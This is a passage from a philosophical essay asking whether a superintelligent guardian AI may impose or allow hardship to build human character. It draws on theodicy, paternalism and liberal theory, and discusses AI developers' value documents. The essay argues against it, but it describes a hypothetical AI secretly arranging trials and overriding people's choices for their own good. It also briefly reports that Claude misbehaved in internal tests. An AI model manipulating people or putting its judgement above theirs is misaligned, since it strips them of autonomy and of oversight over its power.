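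People would also try to change the guardian's mind. Yudkowsky observes that people pray even when there may be no god to hear them, and expects them to pray to anything that resembles one. The sailor might plead for a calm sea instead of learning to read the sky. The sick woman's neighbour could still bring her soup, but the kindest thing would be to beg the guardian to cure her.

### General rules and chosen challenges

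Because people know that gravity makes no exceptions, they study it and build aircraft that fly instead of praying to be spared. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that a superintelligence might give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use. In his *What I Think, If Not Why*, it sets up these rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", until nobody needs it and it disappears. Heitzig and Potham reach a related conclusion from their measure of human power. An AI that maximised this measure would commit in advance to certain responses, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

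General rules need no secrecy, since people can use them only if they know them. The hardships that remain are not tailored to anyone, so a neighbour who helps doesn't disrupt a plan, and his help makes a real difference. However, hardship is less well matched to each person. In the model, treating everyone alike produces a total of 8 instead of 10, though people can recover some of the difference by deciding for themselves how bad the weather has to be before they stay in port.

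The floor under the worst harms needs more care. The $1,000,000 that Maria's first AI guaranteed her was also a floor, and the problem was that it was higher than anything she could earn. With a floor of $20,000, almost all her work would have counted. A flat gift of money avoids even this small problem, but survival can't be given as a flat gift, because the guardian can rescue only people who are about to drown. The sailor's life would no longer depend on his seamanship, but his voyage still would, and he would have a reason not to rely on rescue because he would lose the boat.

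Any exact line between the harms the guardian prevents and those it allows will be somewhat arbitrary, as van Inwagen argues about God. But Jeff Jordan, whom Kraay quotes, replies that even when it is vague how much suffering is enough, there is reason to choose the smaller amount. So a guardian that is unsure whether people need the risk of broken legs should prevent broken legs.

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that improved rules could be as simple as gravity. Preventing every drowning requires something intelligent enough to watch every boat and recognize when a sailor is in real trouble. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can predict them because they reason similarly. He admitted that beings cleverer than people would be harder to predict. Still, swimmers can plan around a lifeguard without understanding the lifeguard's brain, as long as they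 know what the lifeguard will and won't do.

A subtler problem is that a superintelligence might foresee what its rules would do to each person. If it chose the laws of the weather because they would send a certain storm to a certain sailor, it would be secretly setting that sailor an individual trial. To avoid this, it would have to choose rules for their general effects and disregard what it knew about particular lives. People could not easily check that it had done so, although they could check that it kept to the rules afterwards.

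Letting people choose their own challenges can provide much of the tailoring that general rules lack. Suppose the tough student picks a dose of 2.5 and the fragile one picks 1.5, each wrong by half a unit. They grow by 8.75 and 0.75, a total of 9.5. Reasonably good self-knowledge therefore gets them most of the benefit of perfect tailoring. The guardian could improve their choices by telling them honestly what it thought they could manage.

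Some evidence suggests that people would want to keep challenges for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) examined what people want AI agents to do for them and found that their answers depended partly on how much they valued taking part in an activity, as well as on trust and money. It recommends letting people decide which parts of a task to keep. Keeping part of a task is very different from choosing a hardship such as a storm, but the findings do suggest that people care about more than convenience.

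Choice can make a challenge feel less real. As Yudkowsky describes in *31 Laws of Fun*, this happens when people can always take an easy way round the challenge, even if they refuse to take it. A sailor who can end a storm by asking has this problem. He could avoid it by asking the guardian beforehand to ignore such requests until his life was in danger. That would be hard to take back at sea, so the guardian should first make sure he means it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where people give the wrong order one time in ten, the AI does best to ask for confirmation once before it acts.

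General rules and chosen challenges work well together. The rules leave some setbacks that nobody chose or designed, the floor stops those from ruining anyone, and people can look for more difficulty if they want it. In the model, perfect secret trials beat the students' own choices by only 0.5, which seems too little to justify lying to everyone. The gap could be larger with other numbers, and individual trials would still be better for a student who badly needed a challenge but would never choose one.

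Under this combination, the guardian cures the sick woman on the first afternoon, so her neighbour doesn't get the months of nursing her that might have taught him patience. He could still sit with a friend who had failed her exam. Nobody would have decided in advance how disappointed she should be, so if he cheered her up, she would be less unhappy than if he had stayed at home.

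## May a guardian impose hardship on people for their own good?

Even if calibrated adversity works, the guardian hides nothing about it, and it has picked the right virtues to encourage, the guardian would still need a right to impose the hardship. A dentist who is certain that a stranger needs a tooth out may not pull it without the stranger's consent. Whether a guardian could have such a right depends on how it brings the hardship about, who suffers and who gains, and whether anyone asked the people affected.

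### Creating, allowing and withdrawing

A guardian could be responsible for a woman's illness in different ways. It could infect her, decline to cure an illness she already has, or stop supplying a daily drug that had kept her well for years. In each case, she would have the same fever and her neighbour would have the same chance to learn patience.

Many philosophers think it is harder to justify causing harm than allowing it. In "Killing and Letting Die" (1984), Philippa Foot imagines a driver hurrying to save five people. He may drive past someone else who needs rescuing, but he may not run over a man blocking the road, although one person dies either way. One reason for the difference is that people have limited time and strength. Someone who cannot nurse all his sick neighbours can still avoid poisoning any of them. This reason hardly applies to a guardian that could cure a whole city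 without neglecting anything else.

Warren Quinn argues in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989) that a person's body would hardly be her own if others could damage it whenever that produced a better result. This reason does apply here, so it would still be worse for the guardian to infect the woman than to leave her ill.

But leaving her ill might not be much better. James Rachels, in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975), describes a man who will inherit money if his young cousin dies. He goes into the bathroom to drown the boy, sees him slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks this man is as bad as a murderer. A guardian that leaves the woman ill for her neighbour's sake has a kinder motive, but it too could help with almost no effort, and its plan depends on her staying ill. Quinn similarly thinks that someone who lets an automatic train run over a man because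 they want the train to keep going has done more than allow a death. By this reasoning, a guardian uses a storm against a sailor if it leaves the storm alone to test him, but not if it does so because he told it not to interfere. "I only let it happen" would therefore be a poor excuse for calibrated adversity, though a good one for staying out of people's affairs at their request.

A guardian can still say more honestly than God can that it did not cause the suffering it allows. In *Suffering for Redemption*, Stump (1985) answers a critic who compared God to a man who tortures a child to save the world. She replies that the torturer causes the child's pain, whereas the prisoners at Auschwitz would have suffered just the same without God. She has to assume, for the sake of argument, that the world could exist without God. A guardian needs no such assumption, because storms and viruses existed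 before anyone built it. The Philosophers' Magazine compares God to a lifeguard who watches a child drown in a lake he made, after bringing her there. The guardian did not make the lake, but after a century of its care, it would share responsibility for how few people had learned to protect themselves from such dangers.

Withdrawing help can resemble either causing harm or allowing it. In "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid" (1993), Jeff McMahan imagines someone jumping from a burning building towards a net. An enemy who pulls the net away kills the jumper. A firefighter who put the net there, and moves it to catch two other people, lets the jumper die. McMahan thinks it matters who provided the help and whether the help still depended on that person. On this view, a guardian that stopped supplying the daily drug would be letting the woman fall ill, but one that took away an immunity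 it had given her years ago would be making her ill.

People may also have given things up because they relied on the help. If a town closed its hospital because the guardian had never failed, its patients would be worse off after a withdrawal than if the guardian had never come. The guardian would owe them at least enough warning to train some doctors.

### May God bring suffering about?

Some theodicies, including Hick's, hold that God uses suffering to give people valuable opportunities. Ron (2026), in *A Luzzattian world-building theodicy*, calls these opportunity theodicies. They imply that God can have reason to bring suffering about willingly, rather than only to tolerate it.

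Ron develops another version from the work of Moshe Chaim Luzzatto, an eighteenth-century Italian rabbi. In this version, God left the world unfinished so that people could help create it by removing its evils. The worse the world is at the start, the more they achieve by perfecting it. Ron calls this "yo-yo theology" because the further a yo-yo unwinds, the more impressive it is when it rolls back up.

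Other philosophers besides Dore have asked why people should not then inflict suffering on each other, and Ron lists several other replies. God may have a special responsibility for people as their parent and creator, may know them well enough to judge what is good for them, or may not be a moral agent. Only the reply about knowledge could apply to a guardian. The reply about parenthood and creation fails because people created the guardian. If the guardian were not a moral agent, its builders would be responsible for its actions, and ordinary morality binds them.

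Ron's theodicy suggests that a guardian should leave people some of the work of improving the world. But patients would then die while human researchers looked for a cure that the guardian already had. Ron suggests that God makes up for such losses in an afterlife, or by giving everyone further lives, including one in the finished world, but a guardian can offer neither.

The theodicy does not support bringing back evils that people have already defeated. Ron thinks people share more fully in creation when their work lasts, so God has reason not to destroy a finished world just to let them build it again. A guardian that released smallpox to give people something to fight would likewise undo the achievement of the people who eradicated it.

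### What a benefactor may do

Swinburne (2025), in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, starts from powers that most people accept. Parents may send a child to a school she dislikes, and a reasonably just state may tax its citizens, because the parents and the state have done so much for them. In his view, a benefactor may impose suffering only if it does not outweigh the benefits the benefactor has given and can reasonably be expected to give, and only if it is the only way to make some comparable good possible. Since God is a far greater benefactor than any parent, Swinburne thinks God has a far greater right to impose suffering.

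A guardian that had ended famine and cancer would have given people so much that the limit based on past benefits would hardly restrain it. Times Higher Education's *God's less social side* makes a similar complaint about Swinburne's God, whose gift of existence is supposedly so valuable that he can allow a fair amount of harm and still have done more good than harm. But a benefactor does not gain a right to do harm up to the value of the benefit, any more than a surgeon who saves a man's life gains a right to hurt him.

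The requirement that there be no other way is more useful, and it should restrain a guardian more as the guardian grows more powerful and has more alternatives. Parents in a war zone may let a surgeon operate on their baby without anaesthetic if none is available, but a guardian would nearly always have some. Similarly, if it can teach a student persistence through violin lessons, it is not permitted to do so through illness.

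Swinburne also allows benefactors to take risks. He counts a good as a "comparable good" if its chance multiplied by its value at least equals the chance of the evil multiplied by its badness. A guardian that was 90 per cent sure of success could therefore risk an evil nine times as great as the good, or 99 times as great if it was 99 per cent sure. Better forecasts would thus let it risk worse harms. God could compensate the losers after death, but a guardian could not. Swinburne adds that nobody can suffer on earth for much more than a hundred years, and calls death "God's safety barrier", which a guardian would remove if it cured ageing.

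Parents and the state also begin to help us when we are too young to agree to any conditions, so Swinburne has to ask what they may do without our agreement. A guardian that arrived in a world full of adults could ask for their agreement.

### One person's suffering, another's opportunity

Swinburne does not require that the person who suffers be the one who benefits. He argues that parents of twins in a war zone may let one baby go through a painful bone-marrow transplant to save the other, and that a state may conscript young people to defend everyone else. According to the Church Times, the philosopher James Sterba objected in a debate with Swinburne that the goods that come from terrible evils do not necessarily benefit the victims.

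Swinburne again answers that being of use is a good for the victim. He thinks the worth of a life depends more on what we do for others than on what happens to us, and he quotes Jesus's saying that it is more blessed to give than to receive. But a person has to do the giving herself. If a guardian keeps a woman ill without asking her, she hasn't given her neighbour anything, because the guardian has taken it from her. The philosopher Laura Ekstrom, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a God who used people like this would fail to respect their dignity, particularly if they had not volunteered. Conscripts don't volunteer either, but a state's excuse for conscripting them is that it may lose the war without them, and a guardian that can cure the woman has no such excuse.

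Stump explains the victim-centred constraint by contrasting the torturer with a parent. The torturer is repellent because he accepts a child's pain for the sake of a good for the human species. A parent who puts a child with muscular dystrophy through dreadful pain to give her a few more years of life is not repellent at all, because the child herself benefits.

Stump later made the constraint stricter. In a review of her 2010 book *Wandering in Darkness*, Draper explains that if the victim has not consented in any way, the suffering must save her from a greater harm, not just make her better off. Seana Shiffrin similarly argued in 1999 that a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to pull him out of danger, but a doctor may not break it to give him a better memory.

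Better character, like better memory, is usually a benefit that people can do without. A reasonably persistent student would gain from becoming more persistent, but she would be fine as she is. Stump's rule can justify a great deal of suffering because she thinks people are in danger of permanent separation from God, which she considers the worst thing that could happen to them. A guardian could seldom claim to be preventing comparable harm. It might if a careless trainee pilot were heading for a fatal crash, but even then a warning or the loss of her licence would probably be enough to prevent it.

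### Does the same rule bind God, people and machines?

Sterba's own argument, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), starts from the Pauline principle, named after a remark by St Paul, that nobody may do evil so that good may come of it. *Evil and Divine Power* (2021) explains that Sterba applies this principle to God. *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?* quotes a passage in which he imagines parents who let someone brutally assault their children. The parents want the children to grow by forgiving their attackers and other people to grow by comforting the children, but nobody would think this justified allowing the assault.

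Sterba allows exceptions for trivial or easily repaired harms, such as stepping on someone's foot to get off a crowded train, and for wrongs that are the only way to prevent a much greater harm to innocent people. An omnipotent God would never face the second kind of choice, and a guardian rarely would.

Mariña (2022), in *Is There a Right to Hope That God Exists?*, objects that the principle, taken literally, would forbid a painful operation that a small child needs. She prefers to say that nobody may use a person merely as a means. She accepts that one moral law binds both God and people, but thinks it permits different things to agents in different positions. She argues that parents may not make a child suffer for the good of her soul because they don't know what her soul needs and can't ensure that the suffering will turn out well. Their love is also limited, and people often mistake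 a wish to control someone for concern about her good, whereas God has none of these failings.

A guardian would be closer to God than parents are in knowledge, and much closer in power. But it could not guarantee that everyone would come through the hardship, and it could not repair the life of someone who had died. People might also be unable to rule out that its concern for them included a wish to control them. Mariña's argument depends on God combining perfect knowledge, power and love, so it gives a built guardian no more right to impose hardship than it gives parents. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AIs that the world is a simulation for training human minds, but warns that even an AI that believed this should not cause suffering or withhold help in order to build character, because it could see the harm but could not know the benefit.

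Mariña also suggests that God respects people if, once they are fully mature, they see that they needed to suffer. A two-year-old resents rules that she may later be glad of. A guardian might predict very accurately that people will later be grateful, but it could also cause that gratitude. In Mele's example, Beth reflects on the values that brainwashers gave her overnight and approves of them. If the guardian's trials change what people care about, their later gratitude is weak evidence that the guardian had a right to impose those trials.

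### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with someone for her own good without her consent. John Stuart Mill rejected it for adults in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society was justified in using power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral" was not a sufficient reason.

Mill argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. A superintelligence might make that false. But he also thought that a person's own way of living is best because it is his own, and that people develop judgement only by making choices. Better knowledge would not answer either point. A guardian that chose everyone's trials would take away some of the practice in choosing that Mill thought formed character.

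Gerald Dworkin was less strict in "Paternalism" (1972). He argued that rational people know they are sometimes weak or careless, so they might agree in advance to limited interference, as Odysseus did when he told his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. But Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. If they can achieve the same end without restricting anyone's liberty, they must do so, even if it costs more. A sailor who asks a guardian beforehand to ignore his pleas for a calm sea has consented in advance. If a student has made no such request, Dworkin's rule would require the guardian to try offering her a harder course before imposing one.

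Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere only with people who don't know what they are doing or aren't choosing freely. Mill would allow someone to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once the man understands the danger, a soft paternalist would let him cross, but a hard paternalist might still stop him.

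Soft paternalism would let a guardian make sure that a student understood what she would lose by taking an easy course. If she still chose it, only hard paternalism could justify forcing her to take the difficult one. The usual examples of hard paternalism give little support for imposing calibrated adversity. A seat-belt law imposes a small inconvenience to prevent a serious injury, whereas calibrated adversity would hurt people to improve them. Compulsory schooling is a closer precedent, but it applies to children.

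### Living at someone else's mercy

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit's example in *Just Freedom* (2014) is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes. She is unfree because she can do these things only as long as he is willing to indulge her.

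This objection applies to a guardian even before it imposes any hardship. If it cures everyone today but could stop whenever it chose, people depend on its goodwill and may start to flatter it. A promise never to abuse its power would not be enough, since a kind master could make the same promise. On Pettit's view, power need not dominate people if they control it, for example through elections, courts and a real chance to challenge decisions. People would therefore have to be able to overrule the guardian, and it would have to let them.

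Under that sort of control, voters could ask the guardian to keep professional examinations hard, as they might ask any government. But a majority could also vote for hardships that fell mostly on other people, so each person would still need a way out. The guardian could easily excuse someone from a particular trial, but leaving its care altogether would mean going back to tuberculosis and famine, which hardly anyone could realistically choose. If it cured only those who accepted its trials, almost everyone would accept, and their consent would mean as little as that of workers who take a bad contract from the only employer in town. For their consent to be meaningful, the guardian would have to help people whether or not they accepted its trials.

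### The student and the sick woman

Examiners set a standard because patients and passengers need competent doctors and pilots. A student who falls short has no right to pass, and a guardian does not wrong her by refusing to lower the pass mark. Mill would accept this, since the standard protects other people. Sterba could accept it too, because he thinks God, like a just state, should prevent the serious consequences of wrongdoing but need not prevent every setback.

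If the guardian instead raised the pass mark for one student to strengthen her character, she would be the one to benefit, so the guardian would satisfy the basic victim-centred constraint. But it would not be saving her from anything worse, and a lost year is neither trivial nor easy to repair, so it would need her consent. If she asked for the higher pass mark, knowing that failure would mean losing a year, she would have no complaint.

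The illness is much harder to justify. Paternalism cannot justify it, because the guardian would not be keeping the woman ill for her own good. Swinburne allows one person to suffer for another's benefit, but only if there is no other way to achieve it, and her neighbour can learn patience without her. Only the woman herself could make it permissible. Suppose she noticed that her neighbour, a lonely man, had become livelier while looking after her, and she decided to put up with another week in bed for his sake. Helping him would then be her own act, and the guardian could leave her ill, provided that it would cure her the moment she changed her mind.

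## Who decides which virtues the hardship should cultivate?

A guardian with people's permission to arrange hardship for them would still have to decide what the hardship was for. Calling the goal "growth" or "character" obscures this decision, because people disagree about what a good character is.

### One insult, four lessons

Martin, a shy man, presents his plan for a playground at a town meeting. A neighbour stands up and calls him a fool, and the room laughs. A guardian could use this insult to start teaching Martin any of several traits. To teach him forgiveness, it could arrange for the neighbour to need his help. To teach him to stand up for himself, it could send him more hecklers, starting with feeble ones. To teach him detachment, it could have people insult him until he stopped caring. To make him better at arguing, it could make sure the next insult contained a good objection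 to his plan.

These courses would interfere with each other. Philosophers usually understand forgiveness as giving up resentment, so a man who has learned not to feel resentment has nothing to give up. A man who has learned to enjoy putting hecklers down may not want to make peace with them. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argued in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988) that people who forgive too readily may lack self-respect.

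Moral traditions would choose different courses for Martin. The Stoics, who thought other people's words could not harm a good person, favoured detachment. Jesus told Peter to forgive a brother who wronged him seventy-seven times. When someone asked Confucius about repaying injury with kindness, he asked how one would then repay kindness, and recommended answering injury with uprightness. Confucian ethics also gives people different duties to parents and to strangers, so it would matter whether the heckler was Martin's father. Nietzsche suspected that people too weak to take revenge call their weakness forgiveness. He admired the French revolutionary Mirabeau, who could not forgive insults because he forgot them.

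Brooding over an insult for years isn't admirable in any of these traditions. They agree more on what would be a failure than on what Martin should become.

A single score for growth would hide the conflict between traits. Suppose one course would raise Martin's forgiveness by 4 points and lower his self-assertion by 1, while another would raise his self-assertion by 4 and lower his forgiveness by 2. If the two traits matter equally, the first course is better, by 3 points to 2. If self-assertion matters one and a half times as much, the second is better, by 4 to 2.5. The guardian could measure both traits perfectly and still not know which course to choose, because that depends on how much each trait is worth.

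### The case for a perfectionist guardian

Perfectionists think the guardian's question has better and worse answers, because some traits and activities really are good for people. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Hurka bases his answer on human nature. He thinks the best life develops a person's body and powers of theoretical and practical reasoning to a high degree.

Joseph Raz gives more weight to autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). An autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, and for that she needs a range of worthwhile options. Raz imagines two people who lack autonomy. A man who has fallen into a pit has enough food but nothing to decide except such things as when to eat it. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, and she needs all her willpower and ingenuity to stay alive, with no time to think about anything else.

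Raz's man in the pit lives rather like Hick's pet in its cage. The hunted woman is more relevant here because she gets constant practice in courage but has no life of her own. A perfectionist who agreed with Raz would therefore object to a guardian that tested people all the time, however brave it made them.

Raz also thinks there are many good kinds of life, and that no one person can combine all the virtues they require. People with one virtue often have little patience with people who lack it, so a forthright Martin might despise a forgiving one. Raz wants governments to offer people good options and discourage worthless ones, but not to force anyone to live well. Steven Wall, in *Liberalism, Perfectionism and Restraint* (1998), similarly wants political authorities to help create conditions in which people can lead valuable lives. So a perfectionist guardian could leave Martin free to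 skip every lesson.

The best argument for such a guardian is that it would affect people's characters whatever it did. If it prevents the insult, Martin may remain gentle and thin-skinned. If it lets people insult each other freely, bold people will run the town meetings while shy ones stay at home. Even a guardian that only kept stable rules and let people choose their own challenges would reward enterprise and self-direction, which a monk who has vowed obedience may not regard as virtues. Since the guardian would foresee these results, perfectionists can reasonably ask why it should ignore which is best. Parents, likewise, cannot raise a child without teaching it some habits, and they try to choose good ones.

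### Reasons that everyone could accept

Many liberal philosophers, including John Rawls in *Political Liberalism* (1993), agree that nobody with power can be neutral in effect. Rawls defends neutrality in the government's aims and reasons. He thinks free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, so at least on basic political questions, governments should act on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. By extension, a government may build a road past a monastery because ambulances need it, but not to make the monks care less about quiet. The monks can accept the first reason even though they will miss the quiet.

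Jonathan Quong argues in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that perfectionist policies are objectionable even when they coerce no one. A state that subsidises opera because opera improves people assumes that they would not use the money well themselves, and so treats them as less than competent adults. A guardian that signed Martin up for lessons in forgiveness would make the same assumption about him.

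Martha Nussbaum objects to Raz in "Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism" (2011). She argues that a state disrespects citizens who live by religious authority when it officially declares that autonomous lives are better. She would have governments give people capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them. Fasting, for example, is a choice only for someone who has enough to eat. Similarly, a guardian could make sure that Martin had the chance to learn how to answer a heckler and let him decide whether to take it.

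Perfectionists reply that people disagree about justice as much as about the good life, yet liberals let governments act on disputed views of justice. Quong answers that people who argue about justice usually share some premises, for example that citizens are free and equal, and so can give each other reasons that both sides recognise. People who argue about whether a life of prayer is worth living may share no such premises. His answer works well for disputes about taxes but less well for abortion, where the dispute about justice depends on some of the deepest disagreements people have.

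The guardian's foresight also makes neutrality of aim harder. Suppose two sets of rules for town meetings are equally fair and equally safe, but one will make people more forthright and the other will make them more patient. Human legislators seldom know such things, but the guardian would. It would have to choose between them without a reason that everyone could accept. It could toss a coin, but a better solution would be to tell each town how each set of rules would change its people and let the town choose.

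Mill had another reason for leaving such choices to people. In *On Liberty*, he wanted society to allow different "experiments in living", because people discover good ways to live partly by trying them. He also thought both "Pagan self-assertion" and "Christian self-denial" had something to contribute, so he would not have wanted everyone to handle insults the same way. A superintelligence might predict the result of an experiment, but whether the result is good depends on someone's standards, and people sometimes change their standards by living differently.

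Mill imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace people with them, because it matters what people are as well as what they do. This is a perfectionist view, and Mill's version of it counts individuality as part of a good life. Many Confucians would value individuality less.

### Are any virtues neutral?

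Cultivating only traits that everyone can use, such as self-control, might not let a guardian avoid the dispute. Monks need self-control to keep their vows, and Martin needs it to think before he replies. But burglars need it too, and Kant observed that coolness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. People also can't practise self-control in general. Martin can practise keeping quiet when he wants to shout, or speaking up when he wants to hide, and the guardian would have to decide which he needed.

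Practical wisdom looks more promising, because a wise person knows when to use each of the other virtues. Martin might forgive an exhausted friend, answer a bully and ignore a drunk. But practical wisdom requires the right goals, and people disagree about which goals those are. Aristotle used this requirement to distinguish it from cleverness, which is skill in finding the means to any goal, good or bad, and so isn't a virtue. A Stoic and a Christian would both advise Martin to be wise, but they would give him different advice about his neighbour.

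The traits with the best claim to neutrality are those people need to live together despite their disagreements. Rawls thought a liberal state could encourage tolerance, civility and a sense of fairness, because citizens with very different beliefs need these to cooperate. A guardian could use the same reasoning to insist that Martin not hit his neighbour and that others at the meeting let him finish speaking. It would leave him to decide whether to forgive the neighbour. This programme is defensible, but it falls far short of Hick's hope that people would grow into the likeness of God.

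### What AI developers say about users' characters

AI developers already face a small version of the guardian's problem, since more than a billion people use AI systems and may change as a result. In *Positive Alignment*, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that AI should support people's flourishing, as users and communities themselves understand it, as well as avoid harm. They accept that a flourishing life may include struggle, moral conflict and sometimes suffering, so an AI that made everything easy might serve people badly.

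Their most useful distinction is between "consented guidance", where people authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, and "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces the goals for them. Suppose an AI stops writing Martin's replies to rude emails, so he has to write them himself. This is guidance if he asked for it because he wants to be less timid, but imposition if the AI decided by itself that he was too timid, even though the emails are just as rude and he gets just as much practice in both cases.

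Laukkonen and colleagues think AI systems shape how people understand authority and identity, and that designers have to choose between values when they fundamentally conflict. They would choose values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, and would spread the decisions among many institutions so that no single developer decided for everyone.

Users and their communities may disagree about which virtues the AI should cultivate. If Martin's church wants its members to learn forgiveness and he wants to learn to hit back, the AI cannot follow both. The proposal's emphasis on consent suggests that Martin's wishes should prevail, but then communities have less authority than the proposal seems to give them.

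*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for instance, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. If someone plans to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision.

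This allows for mild calibrated adversity, in which Claude holds back an answer from a person who wants to learn, but it doesn't support imposing hardship on anyone else. Askell and colleagues also suggest testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. A guardian that secretly sent hecklers to improve Martin would surely fail this test.

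The same document concedes that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and Askell and colleagues aim instead for judgements that a wide range of people can be reasonably comfortable with. A critic in Lawfare asks whose ethics these are, and calls the document "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it puts the autonomous individual at the centre of morality. A Confucian could make the same complaint, since on a Confucian view Martin is first a son and a neighbour.

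*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes Anthropic's later discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about how good character forms. Anthropic does not intend to adopt any one tradition's worldview. Consultation can bring in good ideas but cannot settle what to do when the traditions disagree.

One idea was that a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its own ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, though the company does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. People might benefit from something similar. Martin could ask to be reminded, just before he replies to a heckler, of how he wants to behave. This would help him act on his own idea of good character,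 and he would not need to face extra hecklers.

OpenAI is warier of letting its models judge what is good for people. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for all their users. OpenAI adds that intelligence alone does not settle how to trade off one value against another, and this would be just as true of a superintelligence.

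The company therefore sets a few hard rules and makes most other behaviour a default that users can change. For example, its models should not normally abuse anyone, but they should generally provide a comic roasting if a user asks for one. So Martin could ask to be insulted, choose how harsh the insults were, and stop when he had had enough.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised this guidance around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found little philosophical change in the update (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). But strengthening people's ability to choose involves a view of what is good for them, one close to Raz's, so even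 a developer that tries hard not to judge how people should live ends up with a modest perfectionism.

Companies wrote all these documents, and the public might reasonably want a say. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, expects that such documents might one day go through official democratic processes. Laukkonen and colleagues describe an early experiment in which 1,000 demographically representative people helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model was less biased by several measures and performed as well as before. Public drafting is fairer than leaving the choice to a company's staff, but the minority still has to live with the virtues the majority chooses.

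### A population with one character

People who dislike one company's idea of good character can use another company's model, but a single guardian would leave them no alternative. If it trained everyone in the same virtues, it might make people dangerously alike.

Suppose 50 people are at a meeting where the council proposes something foolish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that somebody objects is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. If the guardian has taught them all to be so detached that each has only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that anyone objects falls to about 39 per cent. If ten of them had not been taught this, it would be about 77 per cent. Detachment may be good for each of these people, but the town needs a few who are annoyed easily enough to object.

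Mill criticised state education as "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and wanted any state schools to be one experiment among many. Askell and colleagues have a similar worry about Claude, which talks with so many people that even small nudges towards its own views could have a large effect on society. They therefore want it to encourage independent thinking.

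Giving people a choice of virtues would help only if they did not all take the same advice. If everyone asked the guardian which to pursue and it recommended detachment to nearly all of them, they would end up alike, though no one had forced them. If it instead produced variety deliberately, for example by bringing up one person in ten to be quarrelsome, it would be giving those people a difficult character for everyone else's benefit, much as it would be using the sick woman if it kept her ill for her neighbour's sake. It would do better to describe what each course does to people, give its own recommendation only when asked, and leave families and communities free to bring up children differently.

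### People who approve of their own training

Asking whether people would endorse something on reflection is a sensible test for a chatbot, but the training a guardian gives people could produce their endorsement, just as it could produce their gratitude. In ten years Martin may be glad he learned detachment, but he might have been just as glad to have learned to stand up for himself, so we cannot tell from his approval which training was better.

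The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that when people accept a justification for someone's power over them, their acceptance does not count if that power produced it. Taken strictly, this would discredit most education, since schools teach children to value what schools do. But most pupils can compare what they learn at school with other views, because they also have parents who disagree with their teachers, friends from other schools and books by people who hated school.

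John Christman, who writes about autonomy, suggests asking whether a person would have resisted a change if they had paid attention to how it was happening. Before starting, the guardian could apply this test to Martin by describing all four courses, introducing him to people who had taken each, and letting him choose or refuse. Afterwards it could remind him exactly what it had done and ask whether he still approved. His earlier answer counts for more, because by the time the guardian asked again it might have taught him not to mind.

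Sincere approval can even make a mistake worse. Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will come to endorse its values on reflection, partly because they think imposed values are brittle and may crack under pressure, while values that someone has examined and accepted are more robust. The same is probably true of people. But if the guardian has taught Martin the wrong virtue, it would be better for that virtue to be brittle, because the more wholeheartedly he accepts it, the less likely he is to notice the error or let anyone correct it.

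Other people can notice when training has changed someone for the worse, provided that they have not all had the same training. A forthright friend might tell Martin, who has been taught to forgive, that he has stopped caring about things that matter, and he might tell her that she has become a bully. If the guardian taught everyone to forgive, nobody would be left to warn Martin, and people would presumably forgive the guardian too. The guardian would therefore need to leave some people untrained and take them seriously when they objected to what it had done to the others.
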